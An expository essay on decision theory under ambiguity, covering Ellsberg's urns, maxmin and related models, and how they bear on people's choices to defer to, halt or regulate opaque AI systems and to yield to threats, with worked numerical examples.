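# How ambiguity about opaque AI systems affects decisions to defer, override or back down

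## Risk, ambiguity and what it means for an AI to be opaque

An AI system is opaque when the people dealing with it cannot inspect or understand how it reaches its decisions. Many of the most capable systems are opaque. Their internal numbers come from training on large amounts of data, and even their designers often cannot say why a given input led to a given output. People who supervise such systems, compete with them or write the rules for them may still have a fair idea of how often the systems go wrong. Not knowing how the systems work may also affect what these people do, beyond the effect of that estimate. Whether it does is a question about decisions under ambiguity, meaning uncertainty where the probabilities are unknown or only roughly known.

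Suppose a hospital can use either of two programs to sort scans into urgent and routine. The first has already read forty thousand scans with known answers and got 15% of them wrong. The second is new, nobody understands how it works, and its few trials gave conflicting results. Asked for the single probability that is their best guess, the hospital's staff say it too will be wrong 15% of the time. This is their point estimate. A mistake does equal harm with either program. There is a respectable argument that the doctor in charge should not trust the second program less than the first, but evidence from a related case, going back to 1961, gives reason to suspect that most doctors would.

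### Knight's distinction and Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar instances. They may know it from calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with house fires. He called the remaining cases "uncertainty" and thought they arose mostly because the situation was too unusual to group with others. Decision theorists now tend to call this second category "ambiguity", which leaves "uncertainty" to cover both.

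Knight cared about the difference because people can pool risks. One of his examples is a champagne maker who loses a steady share of bottles to bursting and treats the loss as an ordinary cost. A hospital can similarly plan for about 150 errors per thousand scans from the tested program, but it can't do this for the new one. Yet Knight held that the distinction made no difference to how a person acts when facing one isolated decision. He imagined a man who knows that an urn holds red and black balls but not how many of each. If the man had to bet, Knight wrote, he would have to act as though the chances were equal.

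Forty years later Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked people about almost the same urn and got a different answer. Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportion. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. A player names a colour, draws one ball and wins $100 if the colour matches. People typically do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but most would rather draw from Urn II than from Urn I, whether they are betting on red or on black.

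No single probability fits both choices. Write p for the chance that a person assigns to drawing red from Urn I.

- Preferring Urn II for the bet on red means that p is less than 0.5.
- Preferring Urn II for the bet on black means that 1 − p is less than 0.5, so p is more than 0.5.

If p, the probability of drawing red from Urn I, were 0.4, it would make sense to avoid Urn I when betting on red, but the player should then choose it when betting on black, which would come up 60% of the time. If p were exactly 0.5, the player should be indifferent between the urns for both bets. Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain avoiding Urn I both times either, because every bet pays the same prize for a win and nothing for a loss.

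Ellsberg's other example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which implies that they think the chance of black is below one third. But they would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which implies that they think it is above one third. Under the "sure-thing principle", adding yellow to both bets should not change which one people prefer. The principle comes from Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms describe a person who always acts on definite probabilities.

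Many people still chose Urn II for a bet on red when it held 49 red balls and 51 black, giving up a small part of their chance of winning to know what that chance was. When Ellsberg supposed that a sample of two balls from Urn I contained one red and one black, people became somewhat less reluctant to draw from it, but the preference for Urn II remained.

The answers Ellsberg gathered are weak evidence. He collected them "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", many of them from fellow theorists, some of whom (including Paul Samuelson) said they would obey the axioms. The answers still carry weight because when Ellsberg showed people that their choices contradicted the axioms, a number of them, including Savage, thought it over and kept their choices.

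Ellsberg argued that people consider how good an outcome is, how likely it is, and the quality of the information behind that likelihood. Quality here means how much information there is, how reliable it is, and how far the sources agree. A person can use all the available evidence to reach a best guess and still ask how much to trust it. That judgment can't be another probability, because anything that bears on the odds should already be in the guess. Ellsberg expected people to find ambiguity in, for example, the performance of a new president and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent.

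Ellsberg imagined a defender of Savage objecting that the estimate already includes the bad possibilities, so worrying about them separately counts them twice. Ellsberg's cautious decision maker replies that he would happily bet on his best guess for pennies, but with more at stake he also wants to know how much he might reasonably expect to lose if the guess is badly wrong. Ellsberg did not claim that this reply settles the matter, only that the people who give it are neither careless nor confused. Ambiguity aversion is now the name for preferring a bet with known probabilities to one with unknown probabilities when the best guess is the same for both.

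### Not knowing how a system works, and not knowing what it will do

An opaque AI system differs from Ellsberg's Urn I in what is unknown. A person facing a machine can be unsure what it will do, how it decides, and how much harm a failure would cause. Opacity is ignorance of how the machine decides. The urn's unknown mixture corresponds to ignorance of what the machine will do, since nobody in Ellsberg's examples doubts how an urn works.

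A system can be thoroughly opaque and carry hardly any ambiguity. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood the mechanism, and they have long given lithium to steady mood without being sure why it helps. In both cases they relied on experience of the results. Similarly, even if the hospital's first program were as opaque as its second, the first program's 15% would still be a risk in Knight's sense, provided that future scans resemble the forty thousand already tested.

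Ambiguity can also exist without opacity. On 4 June 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into its first flight, broke up and exploded, as the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) recounts. Both of its inertial reference systems, the units that track a rocket's position and motion, had failed simultaneously, according to *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the findings. They were running software carried over from the older Ariane 4, where it had worked. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster, and one number became too large for the space the program had set aside for it. Engineers could read every line of that code, but reading it did not give them a record of how it behaved on this rocket.

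Opacity and ambiguity tend to occur together. If a tested program is moved to a hospital with different scanners, its error rate is no longer known. Someone who understood the program might be able to work out whether the change of scanner matters, but if the program is opaque, the only option is to test it again. Opacity therefore often produces ambiguity by making it hard to apply a track record from one setting to another. It can also raise people's estimate of the error rate, if they take "nobody understands it" as a sign that the program is unreliable, or make them imagine worse harm, if they suspect that such a program will fail in some spectacular way. All three effects can make people distrust the program, but only the first involves the kind of ambiguity that Ellsberg's urns illustrate.

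### When a spread of probabilities should change nothing

Expected utility is the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up, and take the option with the highest total. Let a correct reading of a scan be worth 10 and a wrong one −40, and let a reading by the doctor unaided be worth 2 on average. The tested program, wrong 15% of the time, is worth

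0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−40) = 2.5,

which narrowly beats the doctor. For the new program, suppose the staff think its true error rate is either 5% or 25%, with even odds. If it is 5%, the program is worth 7.5. If it is 25%, the program is worth −2.5. The average is 2.5 again.

The same holds for any two fixed outcomes. If they are worth a and b, and the second has probability p, the expected value is (1 − p)a + pb. This is linear in p, so its average over any spread of p equals its value at the average p. The program is therefore worth exactly the same whether p is known to be 15% or ranges from 0% to 30% with an average of 15%. A doctor who follows expected utility and accepts the tested program must also accept the new one. The decision can differ only if the spread itself is given weight, as it is in several formal models of ambiguity.

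The result holds for a single decision with fixed stakes and nothing to learn, and these conditions easily fail. Suppose there are two scans instead of one, and two errors together do far more than twice the harm of one. The chance that the tested program gets both wrong is 0.15², or 2.25%, if its errors are independent. For the new program it is the average of 0.05² and 0.25², or 3.25%, because if the program is unreliable, it is unreliable on both scans. Even someone who strictly maximizes expected utility would therefore prefer the tested program.

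The chance to learn matters even more. If the hospital could discover the new program's true error rate before relying on it, it would use the program if the rate was 5% and the doctor if it was 25%. That gives an average of (7.5 + 2)/2 = 4.75, compared with 2.5 for using the program without knowing the rate. Waiting for a test is therefore worth up to 2.25, minus any loss from the delay. Waiting has no such value for the tested program, since its rate is already known. So an overseer who waits for more results before using an unfamiliar system may not be averse to ambiguity.

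This suggests testing any claimed effect of ambiguity by checking whether behaviour changes while the point estimate and the stakes stay fixed. The relevant estimate is the person's own, which is harder to keep fixed than the one given in the instructions.

In an experiment on AI shopping assistants, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026, *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*) gave 610 people online a choice between a standard basket of goods worth 20 coins and an AI-personalised basket worth 35 that carried some chance of a 30-coin price rise later. Some participants learned that the chance was 30%. The others learned only that it was between 10% and 50%, a range with the same midpoint. When the price rise came from a random lottery, giving people a range made no significant difference. About half chose the personalised basket under the known chance, and 56% did under the range. When the price rise came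 from a leak of their personal data, about half still chose the personalised basket under the known chance. Under the range, 42% of those who had shared data on their preferences chose it, as did 34% of those who had shared their age, gender and income.

Erlei and colleagues doubt that ambiguity aversion explains the half of this result that resembles it, because the range was just as wide in the lottery. One explanation they offer is pessimism. At a 30% chance of loss, the personalised basket is worth 35 − 9 = 26 coins on average, 6 more than the standard basket, so a person who maximises the average would refuse it only if their dislike of leaks offset that difference. At 50%, both baskets are worth 20 coins, so even a slight dislike of leaks would lead them to refuse. If people who heard "10 to 50" assumed a risk near 50% when their own data was at stake, more of them would refuse even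 without any aversion to ambiguity. This explanation is plausible but conjectural, and the design can't rule it out because it fixed the midpoint of the range but let participants form their own estimates.

### Who decides, and between what

Three kinds of people face the choice. An overseer, such as a doctor, a pilot or an engineer on watch, is responsible for a system's work. An adversary faces a system used by the other side, such as a taxpayer in an automated audit or a government deciding whether to yield to an automated nuclear threat. One survey experiment gave British members of parliament the government's role. A regulator decides what others may do with the system. All three can defer, override, postpone or back down, though these words cover rather different acts.

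| | Defer | Override | Postpone | Back down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Act on the system's output | Reject the output, stop the system or do the job by hand | Hold the case for a second opinion or more testing | Abandon an attempt to stop the system for fear of what stopping it would set off |
| Adversary | Accept the machine's verdict without a contest | Get a human to reverse the verdict, or disable the system | Play for time | Give up the disputed position so that the threat is not carried out |
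| Regulator | Let the system's decisions stand without human sign-off | Ban it, recall it or require a human decision | Withhold approval until more evidence arrives | Drop a rule when a company or another state threatens to retaliate |

Ambiguity aversion favours the option whose odds are better known. For an overseer, the machine's odds are usually the unknown ones, so aversion favours overriding it. This doesn't always hold, because a doctor's own error rate may be no better documented than the machine's, and two doctors can read the same scan differently. An adversary, such as a government threatened by the machine, knows the consequences of conceding but not those of standing firm, so the same aversion should lead it to give way.

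Regulators have the least information to guide them, since banning a system and permitting it can both have consequences whose probabilities nobody can estimate. Ellsberg expected cautious people in this position to favour whatever they are already doing because its risks feel familiar, though he added that this feeling could be self-deceptive. Regulators who behaved this way would postpone approval of a system not yet on the market and leave alone one that millions of people already use.

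## How decision theory turns one forecast into different choices

An AI system is about to install an update on a hospital's computer network, and the engineer on duty can let it proceed or halt it. As with the scans, a success is worth +10 and a failure −40. Halting leaves the network as it is, which is worth 0. If the update fails with probability p, the expected value of proceeding is 10 − 50p, which is positive when p is below 20%. The engineer's point estimate is again 15%, so if she follows expected utility, she lets the update run, for an expected value of +2.5.

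But she can't vouch for the 15%. Trials on other networks gave mixed results, nobody can say why, and she thinks the true failure rate could be anything from 5% to 25%. The value of proceeding could therefore be anywhere from +7.5 to −2.5. Averaging over the range with equal weights gives +2.5 again, but if she doesn't trust any particular set of weights, she needs another rule. Decision theorists have proposed many, and four of the best known can lead engineers with the same range and the same stakes to opposite choices.

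### Judging each option by its worst case

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the cautious response its standard form in 1989. The decision maker holds a set C of probabilities instead of a single one. She works out the expected utility of each option under every probability in the set and ranks the options by the lowest figure:

V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)].

Here f is an option, u is the value of its outcomes, and E_p is the average under probability p. The rule is called maxmin expected utility because the person picks the option with the highest minimum. For the engineer, proceeding is worst when the failure rate is 25%, where it is worth −2.5. This is less than 0, so she halts.

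The rule uses the worst probability, which is much less cautious than using the worst outcome. An engineer who considered only the worst outcome, −40, would halt any update that could conceivably fail.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the formula from conditions on preferences, the most important of which is a preference for hedging. In Ellsberg's urn, which holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, a bet on red and a bet on black seem equally good. If a fair coin decides which bet counts, the chance of winning is exactly one half whatever the urn contains. Someone who follows expected utility is indifferent between the coin flip and either bet alone, but a maxmin decision maker prefers the coin flip because it removes the ambiguity.

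An observer who saw only this choice couldn't distinguish the engineer from a colleague who simply believes that the failure rate is 25%. The same problem arose with the shoppers who may have assumed the top of the range when their own data was at stake. A bet on failure would distinguish the two engineers. If each were offered, as a separate deal, a contract that pays 10 if the update fails, the colleague would value it at 2.5. The maxmin engineer would value it at 0.5, because the worst case for this contract is that failures are rare. No single belief about the failure rate can explain both her original choice and this valuation, so researchers who record only whether people halt can't distinguish caution about an unknown probability from a higher estimate of the failure rate.

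The maxmin engineer's choice depends on halting having a known result. Now suppose the update can't wait, and the only alternative to the AI system is a technician who would do it by hand. The AI system has a long record on networks like this one and fails 15% of the time. The technician is new, and the engineer's best guess is that he fails 14% of the time, but the rate could be anything from 4% to 24%. Expected utility slightly favours the technician, at 3 against 2.5 for the AI. Maxmin uses his highest possible failure rate, which gives 10 − 50 × 0.24 = −2, so the engineer defers to the AI even though her best guess favours the technician. Maxmin will often favour the AI in this way where an employer logs every software error but few staff errors.

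### Giving the worst case less than full weight

Maxmin is an extreme rule, since the least favourable probability in the set settles the matter however far-fetched it is. An obvious way to soften it is to count the best case too. If α is the weight on the worst case, the rule known as alpha-maxmin values an option at

V(f) = α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility).

Proceeding is then worth α × (−2.5) + (1 − α) × 7.5 = 7.5 − 10α, so the engineer halts only if α is above 0.75. Even with a fairly pessimistic α of 0.7, she lets the update run. A low α produces ambiguity seeking, the opposite of ambiguity aversion. If the range were 12% to 32%, proceeding would be worth −1 at her best guess, the midpoint of 22%, and she would halt if she relied on that alone. With α at 0.25, she would value proceeding at +1.5 and go ahead.

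Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant (2007), in *Choice under uncertainty with the best and worst in mind*, proposed a version that needs no range at all. The person keeps a single probability but only partly relies on it, and for the rest she thinks about the best and worst outcomes:

V(f) = (1 − δ) × E[u(f)] + δ × [α × (worst outcome) + (1 − α) × (best outcome)].

In this neo-additive model, δ measures how little confidence the engineer has in her estimate, and α again measures pessimism. If α is one half, the bracketed term for the update is −15 and proceeding is worth 2.5 − 17.5δ, so she halts once δ is above one seventh. A rather small loss of confidence is enough to make her halt because the formula includes the −40 outcome itself.

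The neo-additive formula in effect replaces the 15% with (1 − δ) × 15% + δ × α. When α is one half, this pulls every probability towards 50%. This pattern is called a-insensitivity, because people react too little to differences in likelihood. An engineer like this halts because a 15% chance of failure feels more like 20% or 25%. If the system fails 85% of the time, the same lack of confidence makes failure feel less likely than her estimate. Ambiguity aversion alone would not make her more hopeful about a bad system. Researchers who test only rare failures can therefore mistake insensitivity for aversion.

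Alpha-maxmin has another limitation, which is that only the ends of the range count. If nearly all the engineer's evidence pointed to a rate close to 15%, and one odd trial suggested 25%, she would decide exactly as if the two were equally well supported. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, let her weigh the candidates:

V(f) = E_μ[ φ( E_p[u(f)] ) ].

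She computes the option's expected utility under each candidate probability p, applies a function φ to each result, and then averages the results using weights μ that express how plausible she finds each candidate. If φ is a straight line, the calculation reduces to ordinary expected utility at the average probability. If φ is concave (bends downwards), an expected utility below the average counts against the option more than one equally far above it counts in its favour, so she is averse to ambiguity.

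Let the engineer regard 5% and 25% as equally plausible, so that proceeding is worth either 7.5 or −2.5. One form of φ that Klibanoff and colleagues derive is φ(x) = −(1/a)e^(−ax), where a larger a means stronger aversion. The sure payment that she would find just as good as proceeding is then

−(1/a) × ln(½e^(−7.5a) + ½e^(2.5a)).

This figure is about +1.3 at a = 0.1, so she proceeds, and about −1.1 at a = 0.5, so she halts. She switches near a = 0.24. As a grows without limit, the figure approaches the maxmin value of −2.5, which is why Klibanoff and colleagues describe maxmin as the case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

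Their main claim is that the smooth model separates information from taste. In maxmin, a wider set of probabilities can mean that the engineer knows less or that she is more cautious about what she does know, and the formula does not distinguish the two. In the smooth model, the weights μ describe her information and φ describes her attitude to it. Epstein (2010), in *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, uses thought experiments like Ellsberg's to argue that the model's foundations do not support this separation. In practice, if explaining how a system works makes overseers halt it less often, it would be useful to know whether they now see less ambiguity or only mind it less.

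### Keeping the status quo

Each rule so far produces a verdict on any pair of options. The economist Truman Bewley, in work that he circulated in 1986 and published in 2002, allowed for people who have none. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, state his unanimity rule in this form:

f is at least as good as g if and only if E_p[u(f)] ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every p in C.

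Proceeding is better than halting if the failure rate is 5% and worse if it is 25%, so the engineer can't rank the two. She still has to choose, and Bewley suggested that people keep the status quo unless the alternative is better under every probability they consider. Hill (2018) includes this tendency among the behaviours that incomplete preferences help to model.

Under Bewley's rule, the engineer's choice depends on which option is the status quo. If the update needs her approval, she withholds it. If the update runs unless she presses a stop button, she lets it run. Her beliefs and the stakes are the same in both hospitals, so whoever designed the approval procedure has in effect made the decision. Expected utility and maxmin would each recommend the same choice in both hospitals.

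The inertia can be strong. The engineer would approve the update if proceeding were worth 2.5 more, which would raise its value at a 25% failure rate to zero. She would stop an update that is already running only if proceeding were worth 7.5 less, which would remove its advantage at a 5% failure rate. For any change between those two, she leaves things as they are.

However, ambiguity that affects both options equally causes no inertia. Suppose the engineer is unsure only about how fragile the network is. On a sturdy network, the AI system fails 5% of the time and the technician 4%. On a fragile one, they fail 25% and 24% of the time. The technician's failure rate is one percentage point lower at every level of fragility, so she gives him the job even if the AI system was the default. If the two failure rates could vary separately, she would again stay with the default.

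Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues show that Bewley's unanimity rule and maxmin are closely related. They distinguish choices that a person can convince others are right from choices that others can't convince her are wrong. Bewley's rule covers the first kind, but it leaves some pairs of options unranked. One way to rank them is a principle they call "default to certainty", under which a person chooses a certain option over an uncertain one unless the uncertain one is at least as good under every probability she considers.

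The network example shows how this leads to maxmin. If the engineer is offered a certain loss of 2 instead of proceeding, she takes it, because proceeding is worth −2.5 at a 25% failure rate and so isn't better under every probability. She refuses a certain loss of 3, because it is worse than proceeding under every probability. She switches at a certain loss of 2.5, which equals the worst-case value of proceeding.

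A maxmin engineer therefore resolves every deadlock in favour of known odds, while a Bewley engineer resolves it in favour of whatever is already happening. In the formal result, "certain" covers lotteries with known probabilities, which is why the maxmin engineer chose the well-tested AI system over the new technician. If an opaque system is already running and stopping it is safe, the maxmin engineer stops it and the Bewley engineer leaves it running.

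### Stopping early and waiting

Overseers can often delay a decision, and risk and ambiguity can have opposite effects on whether they do. Nishimura and Ozaki's *Search under the Knightian Uncertainty* (2001; final version 2004) models an unemployed worker who receives job offers one at a time and has a reservation wage, the lowest offer she will accept. Her reservation wage rises when wages become more spread out but she still knows their distribution, because she can turn down bad offers and wait for better ones. It falls when she becomes less sure of the distribution itself, because she judges future offers by an unfavourable distribution but knows what the current offer is worth. She therefore accepts an offer sooner.

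Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *An Experimental Test of a Search Model under Knightian Uncertainty*, Asano, Okudaira and Sasaki (2011) had people search for points in a laboratory and found that they stopped sooner, and set a lower reservation level, when they did not know how the points were distributed. People would also set a lower level if they simply expected worse draws from a distribution they could not see. Outside the laboratory, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options*, Izhakian and Yermack (2014) estimated the ambiguity surrounding companies' shares and compared it with when executives cashed in their stock options. Executives held on longer when the share price was volatile and cashed in earlier when ambiguity was high.

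But ambiguity can also make people wait. *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) models a firm that owns a patent and must decide when to build the factory that will use it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the factory costs 100 and would earn 35 this year. Next year it would earn 160 in a boom or 40 in a slump, and there is no interest.

- Building now is worth 35 − 100 + 40 + 120p, where p is the chance of a boom.
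- Waiting is worth 60p, because the firm would then build only in a boom, for a profit of 160 − 100.

At even odds of a boom, building the factory now is worth 35 and waiting is worth 30, so the firm builds. If the chance of a boom could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the worst case for both plans is 40%. Building now is then worth 23 and waiting 24, so a firm that chooses by the worst case waits. The value of waiting falls less because a firm that has waited can decide not to build in a slump, while a firm that has already built is exposed to the full difference between boom and slump.

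Miao and Wang (2011), in *Risk, uncertainty, and option exercise*, reconciled the two results. The outcome depends on whether the ambiguity ends when the person stops. A worker who accepts a job knows her wage, but a firm that builds a factory still doesn't know what it will earn. In one of their examples, an investor can pay 145 for a project whose value starts at 100 and rises or falls by half each period, and a gain one period later counts for only a fifth as much. After one rise the project is worth 150, so investing yields a sure 5. Another rise would take it to 225, a gain of 80. If the odds are known to be even, waiting is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 80 = 8, and the investor waits. If the chance of a rise might be as low as one quarter, waiting is worth only 4, and the investor takes the 5.

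An overseer who can halt an AI system with known consequences is like the worker, and ambiguity about the system should make her halt it sooner. A regulator who can't easily withdraw an approval is like the firm with the patent, and ambiguity should make the regulator delay approval. Retiring a system that many people depend on resembles another of Miao and Wang's cases, a firm deciding whether to leave its industry. If the firm is also unsure what it would earn elsewhere, ambiguity can make it hesitate to leave. A regulator who delays new systems and leaves old ones in place may therefore be following the worst-case rule in both decisions, even though this could look like inertia.

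Waiting can also bring information, as it did with the hospital's untested program, and the models value that information differently. Suppose a test would show the engineer whether the update's failure rate is 5% or 25%. If she follows expected utility and finds the two rates equally likely, the test is worth up to 1.25 to her. In the smooth model with a = 0.5, she would have halted without the test, and it is worth up to about 1.34.

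An engineer who follows the maxmin rule and regards every mix of the two rates as possible would pay nothing for the test. In her worst case the rate is certainly 25%, so the test would only confirm that she should halt. A strict worst-case rule can therefore support a ban without giving any reason to find out whether the ban is needed.

### Whether ambiguity aversion is rational

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that aversion to ambiguity is a mistake, even if it is common. They use a test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler themselves, under which a choice is rational if the person who made it would not be embarrassed to hear it analyzed, without learning any new facts. Ellsberg's subjects often passed this test. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that those subjects considered only single bets, and that people are embarrassed when one decision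 follows another.

Their example uses an urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion, and a prize of 10. A maxmin player values a bet on "red or yellow" at 6.67, since 80 of the 120 balls are certain to win. She values "black or yellow" at 3.33, since there may be no yellow balls, so she bets on "red or yellow". Someone draws a ball, tells her that it isn't yellow, and lets her switch to black. Now the chance of red could be anything from 0 to two thirds, and the chance of black anything from one third to 1. Black has the better worst case, so she switches. She would have won anyway if the ball had been yellow, so she has ended up with "black or yellow", which she had valued at half as much, and she could have foreseen this before the draw.

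Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that if she doesn't foresee that she will switch, she can lose money for certain. She would pay a small fee for "red or yellow" with the right to switch, even though "black or yellow" is available for free, and then switch to "black or yellow". Whichever ball is drawn, she is worse off by the fee. If she does foresee the switch, she would pay up to 3.33, on these figures, not to hear whether the ball is yellow. Similarly, an engineer who has to prepare for one of three faults in an AI system could pay to keep a diagnostic log closed, if the odds have the same structure as the colours in the urn.

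She could instead resolve to stick to her first plan. Then, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out, money she has already spent starts to affect her choices. Suppose she can bet on either red or black, with no payout on yellow, and can also buy an extra prize that pays out on yellow. If the prize is priced at 3, she buys it and plans to bet on red. If it is priced at 4, she doesn't buy it and plans to bet on black. Once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, the prize is irrelevant and any money she spent on it is gone. She now faces the same choice whatever the price was, but sticking to her plan means betting on red if it was 3 and black if it was 4.

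Defenders of the models have tried to fix this. Hanany and Klibanoff propose that she discard any possible mixture that would make her abandon her plan, here those with fewer than 20 red balls. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that her beliefs about the urn would then depend on what she had bought. Miao and Wang's stopping models avoid reversals by taking the worst case afresh at each step, but this can undervalue a bet. In the urn, the worst case is no yellow balls at the first step and no red balls at the second. A player who reasons this way values a bet on "red or yellow" at zero, although she knows that 80 of the 120 balls would win.

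Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that the choices people make in Ellsberg's experiment come from a habit that serves them well when an opponent can rig the odds but that they misapply to an urn nobody has rigged. They exempt Bewley's approach from their criticism.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) defend the other side in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, starting with the question of where a probability should come from. In one example, a health official must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard set for newborns. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and cause others, at unknown rates. The official could pick a probability, calculate, and be consistent, but would then have to tell bereaved parents that the decision rested on an arbitrary number. In the other example, a government is considering war against a country it suspects of building nuclear weapons.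 If the best decision at a probability of 90% differs from the best at 20%, and the experts can't agree on a figure, it isn't obviously rational to choose 90% and act on it.

Gilboa and colleagues argue that rational beliefs need support from evidence as well as consistency. A person who starts out certain that smoking is harmless, and so never changes her mind, violates none of Savage's axioms. They see two usual ways to act without a justified probability, which are to keep the status quo or to plan for the worst case (maxmin). They admit that keeping the status quo can excuse mere status quo bias and that maxmin violates the sure-thing principle. But they doubt that this principle has much force when a person sees the result of only the option she picks, as when an engineer halts the update and never learns whether it would have failed.

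Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) grant in *Rejoinder*, a reply to their critics, that the standard theory doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable. This matters most for a single decision about an unfamiliar system, where the engineer may have produced the 15% because someone asked for a number. Their examples don't apply to such a decision, because each requires someone to receive partial information and then choose again. Both happen often when an engineer oversees an AI system day after day. Daily oversight also builds a record that can justify a probability, so the longer the engineer has watched the system, the less reason she has to judge it by its worst case.

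## How ambiguity changes threats and concessions in game theory

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Someone facing a threat makes such a decision. Her opponent chose the threat to influence her and may have deliberately made its odds hard to judge. By contrast, the update on the hospital's network succeeds or fails regardless of what the engineer thinks of its chances.

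### Chicken and threats that leave something to chance

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who swerves while the other goes straight loses face, and if neither swerves, they crash. Suppose going straight is worth 10 to a driver if the other swerves and −100 if they crash, while swerving is worth −5 if the other goes straight and 0 if both swerve. If q is the chance that the other driver goes straight, then going straight is worth 10 − 110q on average and swerving is worth −5q. Going straight is better when q is below about 9.5%.

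A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would do better by changing only their own. In the two obvious equilibria of Chicken, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In a third, each driver goes straight with a probability of about 9.5%. Both drivers swerving for certain is not an equilibrium, because a driver who expected the other to swerve would go straight.

Ambiguity can still lead both drivers to swerve. Suppose each thinks the probability that the other will go straight is between 0 and 18%. Two drivers who rely on the midpoint, 9%, both go straight and crash. Two who follow maxmin expected utility judge each option by its expected payoff at the worst probability in the range, here 18%. They value going straight at −9.8 and swerving at −0.9, so both swerve. Each then sees the other swerve, which is consistent with the range they started from.

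*Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) points out that no state would deliberately launch a strategic nuclear strike unless its own existence were at stake, so a plain threat to launch one is hard to believe. The economist Thomas Schelling's solution was a "threat that leaves something to chance", which Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, explains as using the risk that neither side can fully control escalation.

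*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, describes a hitchhiker who pulls a gun on a driver. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. If the car were safe below sixty and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would never reach sixty, and the hitchhiker would know it. The threat works because high speed makes a crash possible but not certain.

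Suppose now that a government must decide whether to give up a disputed island. Backing down costs it 5. Standing firm is worth 10 if its opponent does not carry out a threat and −100 if it does. If q is the threat's credibility, meaning the probability the government assigns to the opponent carrying it out, standing firm is worth

10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q.

This is better than −5 if q is below 15/110, or about 13.6%. In Schelling's general version, the target gets 0 for backing down, 1 for defying the threat successfully and −X if the opponent carries it out. The threat works if the probability that the opponent carries it out is above 1/(1 + X). On that scale, X is about 6.3 for the government, which gives the same 13.6% threshold.

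Schelling adds that the opponent should choose the lowest probability that works, because a threat can fail for reasons unrelated to its size. The message may never arrive, or the government may care far more about the island than anyone supposed. In those cases, a higher probability only makes disaster more likely.

### Backing down when the estimate stays the same

Suppose the government estimates the probability at 10%. Standing firm then has an expected value of −1 and backing down −5, so a government that maximizes expected utility stands firm. If it thinks the probability could be anything from 2% to 18%, the expected value of standing firm ranges from 7.8 to −9.8. A maxmin government judges each option by its worst case, so it backs down because −9.8 is worse than −5.

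For a maxmin target, ambiguity can therefore substitute for risk. If the range extends eight percentage points either side of its midpoint, the midpoint only has to be above 5.6% for the top to exceed 13.6%. Wright (2016), in *Risk and Ambiguity in the Gray Zone*, tells policymakers that they can manipulate both risk and ambiguity. This matters to a threatener that is exposed to the risk it creates. If it can persuade the target that the odds are unclear, it can get the same concession with a smaller average chance of disaster.

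This depends heavily on the target's attitude to ambiguity. Under alpha-maxmin, which gives the worst case a weight of α and the best case 1 − α, standing firm is worth 7.8 − 17.6α, so the government backs down only if α is above about 0.73. If α is low enough, the government may stand firm when backing down would be better on its best guess, just as an ambiguity-seeking engineer may approve an update that she would reject on her best guess.

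A government that backs down from a threat may be doing so because of a-insensitivity, the tendency to treat uncertain probabilities as closer to fifty-fifty than they are, instead of ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown probabilities. Catastrophic threats are usually unlikely to be carried out, and a-insensitivity leads people to give unlikely events too much weight, so both favour caution.

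An ambiguity-averse government and an insensitive one would respond differently to a milder but more likely threat. If the opponent's punishment were worth −10 instead of −100, the government should stand firm at any probability of punishment below 75%. Suppose its best guess is 80%, with a range from 72% to 88%. An ambiguity-averse government backs down, as it would if it trusted its best guess. An insensitive government that gives 80% of the weight to its best guess and 20% to an even chance puts the probability at 74% and stands firm.

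### Contests of endurance

Many confrontations offer repeated chances to back down. In a war of attrition, both sides keep spending to stay in, the first to quit loses the prize, and neither can recover what it has spent. Strikes sometimes work this way. In an all-pay auction, each side commits a sum at the start, the higher sum wins, and both sides pay, as when two lobbies spend money to sway the same law. Under the usual simplifying assumptions, players who maximise expected utility spend the same on average in both.

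In *Ambiguity aversion in the all-pay auction and war of attrition*, Stong (2018) analysed maxmin players who do not know how much their rivals value the prize. In the war of attrition, ambiguity can make every player bid less, however much they value the prize. In the all-pay auction, it makes players with low values bid less and players with high values bid more. Total expected spending is lower in the war of attrition than in the all-pay auction.

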